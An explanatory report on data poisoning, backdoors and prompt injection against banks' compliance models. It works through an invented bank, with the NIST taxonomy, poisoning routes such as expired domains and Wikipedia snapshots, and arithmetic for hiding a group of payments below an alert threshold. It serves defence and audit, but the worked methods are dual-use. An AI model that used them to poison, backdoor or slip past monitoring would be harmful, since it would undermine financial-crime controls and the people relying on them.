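# Data poisoning and model tampering: how the attacks work and why a corrupted compliance model is hard to audit

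## Compliance models and the kinds of attack on them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Model tampering changes the trained model itself. An attacker can use either to make a model useless. A selective attack, which is more awkward, leaves the model working for nearly everybody but makes it give a wrong answer in the few cases the attacker cares about. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, language models and models of tabular data, the kind that banks hold.

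A compliance model is a model whose output helps decide whether a customer, payment, application or document meets a legal or internal rule. Banks use such models to monitor payments for money laundering, check names against sanctions lists and score credit applications. Insurers score applicants similarly, and language models now review documents that clerks used to read. One reason for the interest, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024), is that compliance work has been labour-intensive and its results uneven. At the time, some of the largest institutions had invested heavily in machine learning, while most smaller ones had held back because of the cost and uncertainty about how much credit supervisors would give them for using it. Individuals can also be penalised for compliance failures. In 2020 FinCEN,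 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000 over the bank's failures.

### How a bank builds a scoring model

In traditional transaction monitoring, a bank writes rules (such as "flag any account that receives and forwards a large sum within a day"), and investigators decide which flags deserve a suspicious activity report to the authorities. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) adds a supervised model, one that learns from examples with known answers, behind the rules. The model scores what the rules have flagged, so that investigators see the most likely cases first and fewer false alarms. The detector proposed in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) also sits behind a cautious rules-based filter, learns in periodic batches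 and leaves the final decisions to people. Speed matters little because the filing deadlines are loose (60 calendar days in one example). A bank that automates too aggressively also raises its chance of a fine.

The work starts with collecting records, which usually contain more than the payment. The 2026 detector computes features for each account and joins them to the payment table twice, once for the sender and once for the receiver. A customer therefore shapes part of each row he appears in by how he runs his account, and some of the rest by choosing whom to pay.

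Next the bank labels the records, and most of this subject depends on that step. Each label comes from an analyst's past decision about whether a case was suspicious, which is weaker than a finding that anyone laundered money. Banks rarely learn what became of the reports they file, according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) also describes little feedback. Learning from analysts' suspicions is arguably still roughly the right task for a model, since the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, asks banks to report suspicious transactions. But the labels have no outside check. If an analyst closes a laundering case as harmless, in haste or for a bribe, later events are unlikely to correct the record. No bank can review every payment, so many records may also carry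 the label "not suspicious" only because nobody reviewed them.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit its scores to the labels as closely as possible. The bank then picks a threshold. Cases that score at or above it become alerts and go to an analyst, while the rest pass, normally without review. Before the model goes live, the bank validates it by testing it on cases whose correct answers are known. After deployment, the bank monitors the results and periodically retrains the model on newer records, including those the model helped to sort.

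The examples from here on use an invented bank. It has 1,000,000 labelled past records, of which 5,000 are suspicious, and it raises an alert at any score of 0.15 or above. It retrains its model every quarter and validates it on a separate set of 200,000 later records, of which 1,000 are suspicious.

The threshold of 0.15 is 30 times the overall share of suspicious records, which is 0.5%. If the scores are well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 records scoring 0.15 are suspicious. At the threshold, the invented bank is therefore willing to have analysts open 85 harmless records to catch 15 suspicious ones, which treats a missed case as about 5.7 times (85/15) as bad as a needless review. The threshold also determines how far an attacker has to lower a score. If a laundering payment would have scored 0.22, the attacker only has to bring it down to 0.14.

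### A model that reads documents

The hypothetical bank also runs a language model over customer files, which contain company registrations, invoices and letters explaining where somebody's money came from. Unlike the scoring model, which takes a fixed row of values and returns a number, the language model takes text of almost any length, some of it written by the customer under review. It returns a written recommendation, with reasons, to approve the file or refer it to an analyst.

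A developer trained the bank's language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. The bank fine-tuned it again on some of its own past files. Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application in generative AI, more so than in older kinds of AI. The invented bank can open all 1,000,000 of its payment records, but it cannot open the text the developer used to train the model.

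The language model also draws on a policy library. When an analyst asks whether a file meets the rules on, say, foreign trusts, software finds the relevant pages and adds them to the model's input with the question. The advantage of this method, called retrieval, is that the bank can edit a policy and change the model's recommendations the same day, without training anything. Anyone else who can write to the library can change them too. Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in an invoice can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such applications to this weakness.

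American supervisors currently treat the two systems differently. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) applies the term "model" to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. The scoring model fits that description, but a plain rule such as "flag every cash deposit above a set sum" does not. The agencies exclude generative AI because it is too new and fast-changing, so the document reader, arguably the harder system to inspect, has less guidance for now. They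 plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

### Five ways to sort an attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. (It shares the abbreviation AML with anti-money laundering.) The most widely usable taxonomy of the field is by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. They classify an attack along five dimensions.

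The first distinction is between predictive AI, which assigns categories or numbers, and generative AI, which produces content. The invented bank has one of each, but the two types overlap because a generative model can do a predictive job. A document reader that only answers "approve" or "refer" is classifying documents, but it still has all the vulnerabilities of a language model.

Attacks also differ by when they occur in the model's life cycle. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Other attacks happen after the model is deployed. If the bank retrains a model every quarter, each retraining is another opportunity to poison it.

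The attacker's goal can be to break availability, integrity or privacy. An attacker could break availability by flooding the invented bank's analysts with so many false alerts that they stop using the model, integrity by getting particular payments past it, and privacy by finding out which customers the bank has reported. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what a system will produce. For compliance models, the main concern is integrity, because a launderer gains little from a model that everybody can see is broken.

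The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use (which NIST calls "testing data"), or may have query access, meaning that he can submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose the labels. It matters a good deal for banks, because a customer can create as many payment records as he has money for, but an analyst will label them, if anyone does. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time, such as the pages of a policy library.

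The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Researchers assume this mainly to measure the worst case. In a black-box attack, he knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Queries are of limited use against a bank, since *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* reports that banks are not allowed to disclose information about alarms. A customer sees a payment go through or stall and has to guess why. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A common assumption is that the attacker knows how the system turns raw data into features, and Vassilev and colleagues single out finance as a field where this matters. A former employee of the invented bank who remembers the list of account features but has no copy of the model or the data would fit this assumption.

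### Six kinds of poisoning

The table applies the main classes of poisoning to the invented bank. All of its examples are made up.

| Class | What the attacker must control | What changes | What stays normal | Example from the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Often a large share of the training records or labels | Performance on most inputs | Very little | A member of the labelling team swaps labels on tens of thousands of records; the retrained model misses laundering and buries analysts in false alerts |
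| Targeted | Some training records, with or without their labels | The output for a few chosen cases | Nearly everything else | Transfers from two particular shell companies score below 0.15 |
| Subpopulation | Training records in proportion to the size of the group | The output for every case in the group | Cases outside the group | Payments by small freight firms in one region stop raising alerts |
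| Backdoor | Training data or training code, and also the input at the time of use | The output for any input that contains the trigger | Inputs without the trigger | Any transfer with a certain value in one field scores below 0.15 |
| Model | The weights, or the updates that form them | Whatever the attacker builds in | The training data | An engineer swaps the stored weights between validation and deployment |
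| Supply-chain | A model or component that the bank obtains from outside | Whatever the attacker builds in | The bank's own records and procedures | The document reader arrives from its vendor with a backdoor |

A trigger is the pattern, value or phrase that activates a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. Someone has to plant the association in the training data, and someone has to put the trigger into a live payment later. These may be the same person or two different people, and the second act can come long after the first.

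Four of the six rows (availability, targeted, subpopulation and backdoor) describe an attack's effect, while model and supply-chain describe a way in, so a single incident can belong to two rows. The vendor's document reader in the bottom row, for example, is also a backdoor. The taxonomy's own index lists supply-chain attacks beside availability, integrity and privacy violations, as if they were a goal. Its text treats subpopulation poisoning under the heading of targeted poisoning, but it has its own row here because a bank has to check for it differently. A bank can check two shell companies by hand, but it can find an affected group only if someone already suspects which features define it.

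Authors also use these terms differently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, classify 65 papers and use "model poisoning" for any attack that changes the training procedure, even if it also changes the data. Vassilev and colleagues define it by the attacker's control of the model and its parameters. Suppose an insider at the invented bank secretly rewrites one line of the training script. Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning, while the NIST authors would first describe it as "source code control". The term matters less than where the evidence would be, which in this case is the code's history rather than the 1,000,000 records. "Clean label" also has two meanings. Fendley and colleagues use it when a human would agree with the label on the poisoned example; in the NIST taxonomy, and in this report,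 it means that the attacker did not control the label.

The evidence behind the rows is also uneven. Vassilev and colleagues reviewed targeted clean-label attacks and found that, with one exception, researchers had tested them only on images, where an attacker can change each pixel by an invisible amount. Fields in a payment record, such as currency, can't be changed so slightly. Subpopulation poisoning by simple relabelling, however, does apply to tabular data and needs little knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training, although they list a few documented incidents.

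### Evasion, prompt injection and honest mistakes

Evasion changes only the input at the time of use, not the model. A launderer who splits one large transfer into several small ones, hoping for lower scores, is evading. To distinguish evasion from poisoning, we can ask whether the same payment would still have gone undetected if the invented bank had trained its model on untouched records. If so, the launderer evaded the model; otherwise, the training is at fault. A backdoor is therefore poisoning, even though its trigger arrives in an input, because the trigger would do nothing to a clean model.

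Retraining makes it harder to separate evasion from poisoning. A payment that evades the model in March goes into the next training set as "not suspicious", and if enough of them do, the June model learns to classify such payments as harmless. Here, that counts as poisoning only if someone wanted the retrained model to behave in a certain way. A launderer who only wanted to move his money has still damaged the model, but by accident.

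Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instruction, while in the indirect form, a third party hides it in something the model will read. The invented bank has to fear the indirect form, in which the analyst is the user and the applicant puts a line into an invoice telling the model to recommend approval. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the model works as before once the invoice is removed.

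Planting a false page in the policy library is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues call it knowledge base poisoning but file it under indirect prompt injection, which is defensible because no training takes place. In daily operation it works more like data poisoning, because the page stays in the library and can affect every later question that retrieves it, whoever asks and whatever file they have open.

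Some errors are unintentional, such as when a conversion bug multiplies some amounts by a hundred or a tired team closes a backlog of cases without reading them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. These errors can be very hard to distinguish from attacks in the data, because both tend to concentrate in particular kinds of cases. If the invented bank's charities office misreads a policy for a year, the result is a year of wrong labels on charities, and a subpopulation attack on charities would leave much the same traces. The distinction matters most for what the bank does next, because a repaired bug stays fixed, while an attacker who notices the repair may try something else.

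Ordinary computer intrusion is a separate kind of attack. Someone who breaks into the invented bank's systems and raises the alert threshold from 0.15 to 0.40 has disabled much of its monitoring without touching data or weights. NIST leaves such attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. But a compliance officer who sees a sudden drop in alerts has to consider an intrusion too, and it is probably the quickest cause to check.

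### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe a poisoned model mainly with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average. In slightly simplified notation,

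$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} F(y, M(x)),$$

where $T$ is the set of attacked test inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the true answer, and $F$ is a success function that returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. For outputs that are matters of degree, such as how favourably a text describes someone, $F$ may take values in between. For the invented bank's scoring model it is simple: $F$ is 1 when a suspicious record scores below 0.15. An attack without a trigger fits the same formula, with $T$ as the chosen cases just as they are.

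Suppose the invented bank has a backdoored model and a clean one for comparison. It runs both on its 200,000 validation records, then on 500 suspicious records to which a tester has added the trigger. These counts are also invented.

| Test records | Number | Clean model correct | Backdoored model correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not suspicious, no trigger | 199,000 | 195,000 | 194,990 |
| Suspicious, no trigger | 1,000 | 900 | 895 |
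| Suspicious, trigger added | 500 | 450 | 20 |

Clean accuracy comes from the top two rows. For the clean model it is 195,900 out of 200,000, or 97.95%; for the backdoored model it is 195,885, or 97.94%. The attack success rate comes from the bottom row alone: the backdoored model lets 480 of the 500 triggered records pass, which is 96%. Both numbers can be high at once because they are averages over different records, and nothing that happens in the bottom row enters the clean accuracy. (This is also the root of why ordinary validation can miss an attack.)

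The clean model also lets 50 of the triggered records pass, although it has no backdoor, because it misses a tenth of all suspicious records with or without the extra value. An attack success rate therefore needs to be compared with the clean model's miss rate, which the formula does not include. Here the backdoor accounts for the rise from 10% to 96%. If the clean model had missed 60%, the same 96% would be much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

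The two measures are less separate in subpopulation poisoning. The chosen group's records carry no trigger, so they are among the ordinary validation records and slightly affect clean accuracy. If the freight firms from the earlier table supply 10 of the 1,000 suspicious records, a model that misses all ten loses at most 0.005 percentage points of clean accuracy.

A third quantity, the poison rate, is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. It can mislead when one label is rare. If someone at the invented bank relabels 200 of the 5,000 suspicious records as harmless, the poison rate is only 0.02% (200 of 1,000,000 records), but the model loses 4% of its suspicious examples.

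The rarity of suspicious records also makes clean accuracy misleading. A model that never raised an alert would be right on 199,000 of the 200,000 validation records and score 99.5%, better than either model in the table. Fendley and colleagues generalise clean accuracy into a "clean performance metric", which can be any measure that suits the task. For a compliance model, an obvious candidate is the share of suspicious records caught, which is 90% for the clean model, 89.5% for the backdoored one, and zero for the model that never alerts.

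## How corrupted data reaches a training set

To poison a model's training data, an attacker has to get records or labels into it. The invented bank's scoring model learns from the bank's own files, so customers, staff and suppliers are best placed to corrupt it. The bank's document reader learned mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish.

### Customers and analysts

A customer of the invented bank can add payment records to its training data but cannot label them. To add them, he must pass identity checks when he opens an account, risk triggering an alert, and cover the cost of the payments. That cost can be low, because a launderer who moves money between his own accounts loses only the fees. Suppose he controls ten accounts and makes 20 payments a month from each. In a quarter he adds 600 records. That is 0.06% of 1,000,000 records, but if only 300 others look like his, he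 has supplied two-thirds of the examples from which the model learns about payments of that kind. If analysts review some of his payments and report them, however, the model learns to treat similar payments as suspicious, which he wanted to avoid.

Vassilev and colleagues consider this kind of clean-label poisoning realistic, for example in malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus tools supply the labels. They also describe attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor while those readings are being collected can get the detector to treat the same readings as normal later. A bank that retrains on last quarter's payments has roughly the same weakness.

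Analysts' decisions become labels at the next retraining, so an obvious check is to have a supervisor re-read some of the closed alerts. If the invented bank re-reads a random 5%, a bribed analyst who wrongly closes 130 alerts in a quarter has only about a 0.1% chance ($0.95^{130}$) of keeping all of them out of the sample. If she wrongly closes ten, which may be enough to protect one client, the chance rises to about 60%. Even if the supervisor finds one, it looks like an ordinary misjudgement.

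### Contractors, vendors and insiders

The invented bank might hire a labelling contractor to clear a backlog of alerts, or to mark up old customer files for fine-tuning the document reader. The contractor's workers control the labels of the cases they receive, but not the contents. To check the labels, the bank can give some cases to two workers or mix in cases whose answers it already knows. A worker who mislabels only freight firms will still pass unless the checked cases include suspicious freight firms.

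Data vendors sell company registers, ownership records and lists of politically exposed people. The bank joins these to its own records, so one altered entry can change the features of thousands of payments, in both training and live scoring. Comparing two vendors' data can reveal the alteration, but not if both copied it from the same public register.

Insiders such as engineers and database administrators may be able to change anything, including the records' contents, the labels, the code that joins the tables and which records are left out. The bank can limit their access, require a second person to approve changes, and keep logs they cannot edit. The logs are probably the most useful control after an attack, because a careful insider can alter a table and still leave every row looking plausible.

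### Public datasets and web pages

Many public training sets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as a file. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the list stays fixed while the content at those addresses can change. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the old addresses but cannot alter the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address.

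For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images distributed as a list of web links. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.01% to 0.8% of each of the ten datasets it covers (the paper's text and table differ slightly). Older lists contain more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

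Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such small shares matter. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene over 90% of the time. To find out whether anyone still downloads these lists, they bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found one domain that fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements.

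Wikipedia is harder to poison in this way because volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But model developers train on periodic snapshots, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use the previous snapshot to predict when it will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. If he edits the page just before then, his text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but used the errors in these predictions and records of how long reversions take to estimate that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The estimates ignore editing limits and bans, and the researchers do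 not expect anyone to achieve these rates.

Maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, guards against split-view poisoning. Six of the datasets now publish hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool can verify them. But by the paper's 2024 revision, three newer datasets had been released without hashes. Two older collections of faces did have them, but nearly all the download scripts didn't check them. Checking also means discarding many images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had presumably resized or re-encoded most of the others still online.

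For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since reviewers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect roughly 90% of articles ($1 - 2.5/24$) from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the revised paper mentions no change to the snapshots. Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original for comparison and no moderator, so the only remaining check is whatever filtering the model's developer does.

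### Poisoning of systems that kept learning

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists three real cases of poisoning. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it updated in real time from conversations with users. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to teach Gmail's filter to let their later messages through. The attempts are well documented, but the report has no figures for how much the filter changed. In the third case, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, began to misclassify the family.

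All three attacks happened after the system was released and relied on the owner updating it with new outside data. None of the attackers needed to break in. The list includes no banks and no cases that began with a contractor, vendor or insider.

### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

More recent incidents mostly involve chatbots. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so a false page can affect their answers within hours without changing any weights. Press reports often describe these incidents as poisoned training data, which can be tested by asking the same model again with search switched off. If it still repeats the false claim, it probably learned it in training.

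The most prominent case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots echoed the network's claims about a third of the time. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to the articles entering the chatbots' training data. However, Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as referring to "retrieved data", which reaches a chatbot by a different route than training data.

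Later studies have produced very different figures. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots; only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in response to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately asked about subjects that mainstream outlets hardly cover, where a search finds little except the propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues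 also attribute the references they found to such gaps in coverage, not to successful manipulation.

The results of a study by the think tank Demos fall in between. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that, of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified claims from a single EU-sanctioned Russian outlet, while 52% rebutted them. Demos calls the technique "RAG poisoning"; RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

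Some operators want to influence training. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents establish its intent but not whether the plan worked. Wikipedia is a possible path into training, because developers train on it and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Pravda sites among its source links.

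In 2026 opponents of AI took up poisoning as a protest. A project called Poison Fountain, which began in January, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted text. Futurism says this could do damage at a large enough scale, but reports no measured damage. The Reddit forum r/poisonai, also new in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members invented a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a while. The summary linked to its supposed sources, including a site posing as a local news outlet, according to Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026). The links, and how soon the answer appeared, suggest that the story came from live search rather than training data. The same posts could still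 enter a later model's training data, because Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI.

A single false web page can be enough to change what chatbots say. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about his own skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, that is almost certainly too soon for the article to have reached the chatbots through training. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* reports a Cornell University finding that 13 words on a site with user-written content can steer AI research agents fairly consistently. Neither example shows that planted pages changed a commercial model through its training.

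Live search is a concern for the invented bank if its document reader is allowed to look up a company's reputation online. Almost nobody except the owner writes about a small shell company, so he can supply the missing coverage himself with a few favourable pages. The bank's model would then be misled even though its training data was clean.

### How difficult poisoning is in practice

Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning to be difficult in practice, but they also remark that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. These can both be true because placing the data is only part of the work. An outsider who wants a particular behaviour from a commercial language model also has to get past the developer's filters, may wait months without knowing whether the developer used his pages, and can't rehearse on the real training run. Carlini and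 colleagues avoided these problems by training the model in their experiment themselves. The amount of poisoned data needed may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, describes a joint study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests, without citing a source, that banks and hospitals are more attractive targets because their models often rely on narrower data with fewer security checks. The claim about narrower data is plausible, and narrower data gives each corrupted record more weight. But a stranger cannot write to a bank's payment table without opening an account, which leaves a name on record, though the name may be false.

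On balance, the NIST view fits outsiders who want a specific effect on a large commercial model. It fits less well where the owner regularly retrains a model on material from the people it is meant to catch, as in the Gmail and VirusTotal cases and in transaction monitoring. An insider may find the attack technically easy and be deterred mainly by the risk of discovery. The lack of known cases at banks is only weakly reassuring. Tay's failure was public within a day, but a launderer who had poisoned a bank's model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the bank might too if it found out.

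## Poisoning that shifts decisions without a trigger

An attacker who can get records or labels into a training set still has to choose which ones. He wants the retrained model to misjudge ordinary inputs, so that nobody has to add a trigger to a payment later. But the bank does the training, and he can influence the result only through the data. Researchers therefore describe poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. In notation close to that of Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, the problem is

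$$\max_{D_p,\ |D_p|\le b} G(\theta^*) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell(D\cup D_p,\ \theta).$$

Here $D$ is the genuine training set, and $D_p$ is the set of poisoned records, of which the attacker can afford at most $b$. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's scores fit the labels less well. The right-hand side is ordinary training. The bank looks for the weights with the lowest loss on all the records together, without knowing which are poisoned, and ends up with $\theta^*$. $G$ is the attacker's own score for the finished model. A launderer might use the share of his planned payments that score below 0.15. (If he relabels existing records instead of adding new ones, the poisoned records replace part of $D$.)

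The choice of $G$ determines the type of attack. $G$ counts errors on all inputs in an availability attack and on a few chosen cases in a targeted attack, with subpopulation poisoning in between. In each case, the attacker can find $G$ for a set of poisoned records only by training a model on them, and there are far too many possible sets to try. Most of the methods below are ways around this problem.

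### A group of 200 records

Suppose that 200 of the invented bank's 1,000,000 records come from small freight firms in one region, and that 60 of them are suspicious. A model that learns the group's rate scores each of these records 60/200 = 0.30, twice the alert threshold. The attacker can bring the score below 0.15 by adding 201 false "clean" records with the same profile, or by relabelling 31 of the suspicious ones as harmless:

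$$\frac{60}{200+201}\approx 0.1496 \qquad\qquad \frac{60-31}{200}=0.145$$

The additions amount to 0.02% of the training set and the relabelled records to 0.003%. In general, if $s$ of a group's $g$ records are suspicious, the suspicious share falls below a threshold $t$ after more than $s/t-g$ additions. This number does not depend on the size of the whole training set, so a bank with 100 million records would be no safer.

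Overall accuracy hardly changes. If the group is equally common among the 200,000 validation records, 40 of them belong to it, and 12 of those are suspicious. The clean model raises an alert on all 40 and is correct on 12, while the poisoned model passes all 40 and is correct on 28. Poisoning therefore raises accuracy slightly, by 16 records or 0.008 percentage points, and gives the analysts 28 fewer false alerts to read. The share of suspicious records caught falls from 90% to 88.8%, but with only 1,000 suspicious records in the validation set, chance alone moves this figure by about a percentage point from quarter to quarter.

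This arithmetic assumes that the model treats the 200 records as interchangeable and learns their rate exactly, as a decision tree does if they all fall in the same leaf. A real model also uses the features that differ between them. If the suspicious firms tend to have newer accounts, the model will score them above 0.30, and the attacker's additions will help him mainly if they come from new accounts too. But many models pull the scores of small groups towards the overall rate, here 0.5%, which would make the attack easier.

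A customer could attempt the additions by making payments that are harmless in themselves. Each payment would raise an alert while the group still scores 0.30, but an honest analyst would close the alert and so supply the label the customer needs. A dishonest analyst could do the relabelling by wrongly closing 31 alerts. The supervisor's 5% sample would miss all 31 about 20% of the time.

### Flipping labels

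Label flipping leaves a record as it is but changes its label, from $y$ to $1-y$ if the labels are 0 and 1, in the notation of *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an availability attack of this kind may need a large percentage of the data, and the invented bank shows why. If someone flips a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels, a group with a true rate of $p$ ends up with a rate of

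$$p' = p + \varepsilon(1-2p).$$

Flipping 5% of all labels at random moves the freight group from 0.30 to 0.32 and a group with almost no risk from 0 to 0.05, so neither crosses the threshold. To flood the analysts with false alerts, the attacker would have to flip about 15% of all labels, or 150,000. If he flipped only suspicious labels at random, he would need to flip more than 2,500 of the 5,000 to hide the freight group, compared with 31 if he picked them from the group itself.

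The formula leaves out the noise that random flips add when a model has little data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on images of handwritten digits. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, by 7 percentage points. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never fell by more than 0.75 points.

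Figures for financial data are less consistent. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, cites an insurance experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. They flipped fraud and non-fraud labels at random and trained a random forest, and they report a 22% loss of accuracy in their abstract. The effect is surprisingly large for so few random flips, given how well the random forest held up on the digits. Kure and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may be specific to their datasets, so the figures are a poor guide to what a bank should expect.

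Aiming the flips at one case reverses the ranking of the models. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, used 30 public tables, gave each model at most 2,400 labelled rows, and then replaced one row with a mislabelled but otherwise exact copy of a target row. This changed a random forest's prediction for 98.7% of the targets it had originally got right, compared with 52% for CatBoost, another widely used tree-based method, and 1.8% for logistic regression.

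The likely reason is that each tree in a random forest trains on a random draw that includes any given row about 63% of the time. A fully grown tree trained on the copy gives the target the copy's label, so most of the trees misclassify it. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to the whole table, and a single row barely affects them. Alparslan's threshold was 0.5. At the invented bank's threshold of 0.15, one copy could hide a payment that would have scored 0.22, because only the other 37% of the trees would still contribute to its score, lowering it to about 0.08. A payment that would have scored 0.90 would still score about 0.33 and raise an alert.

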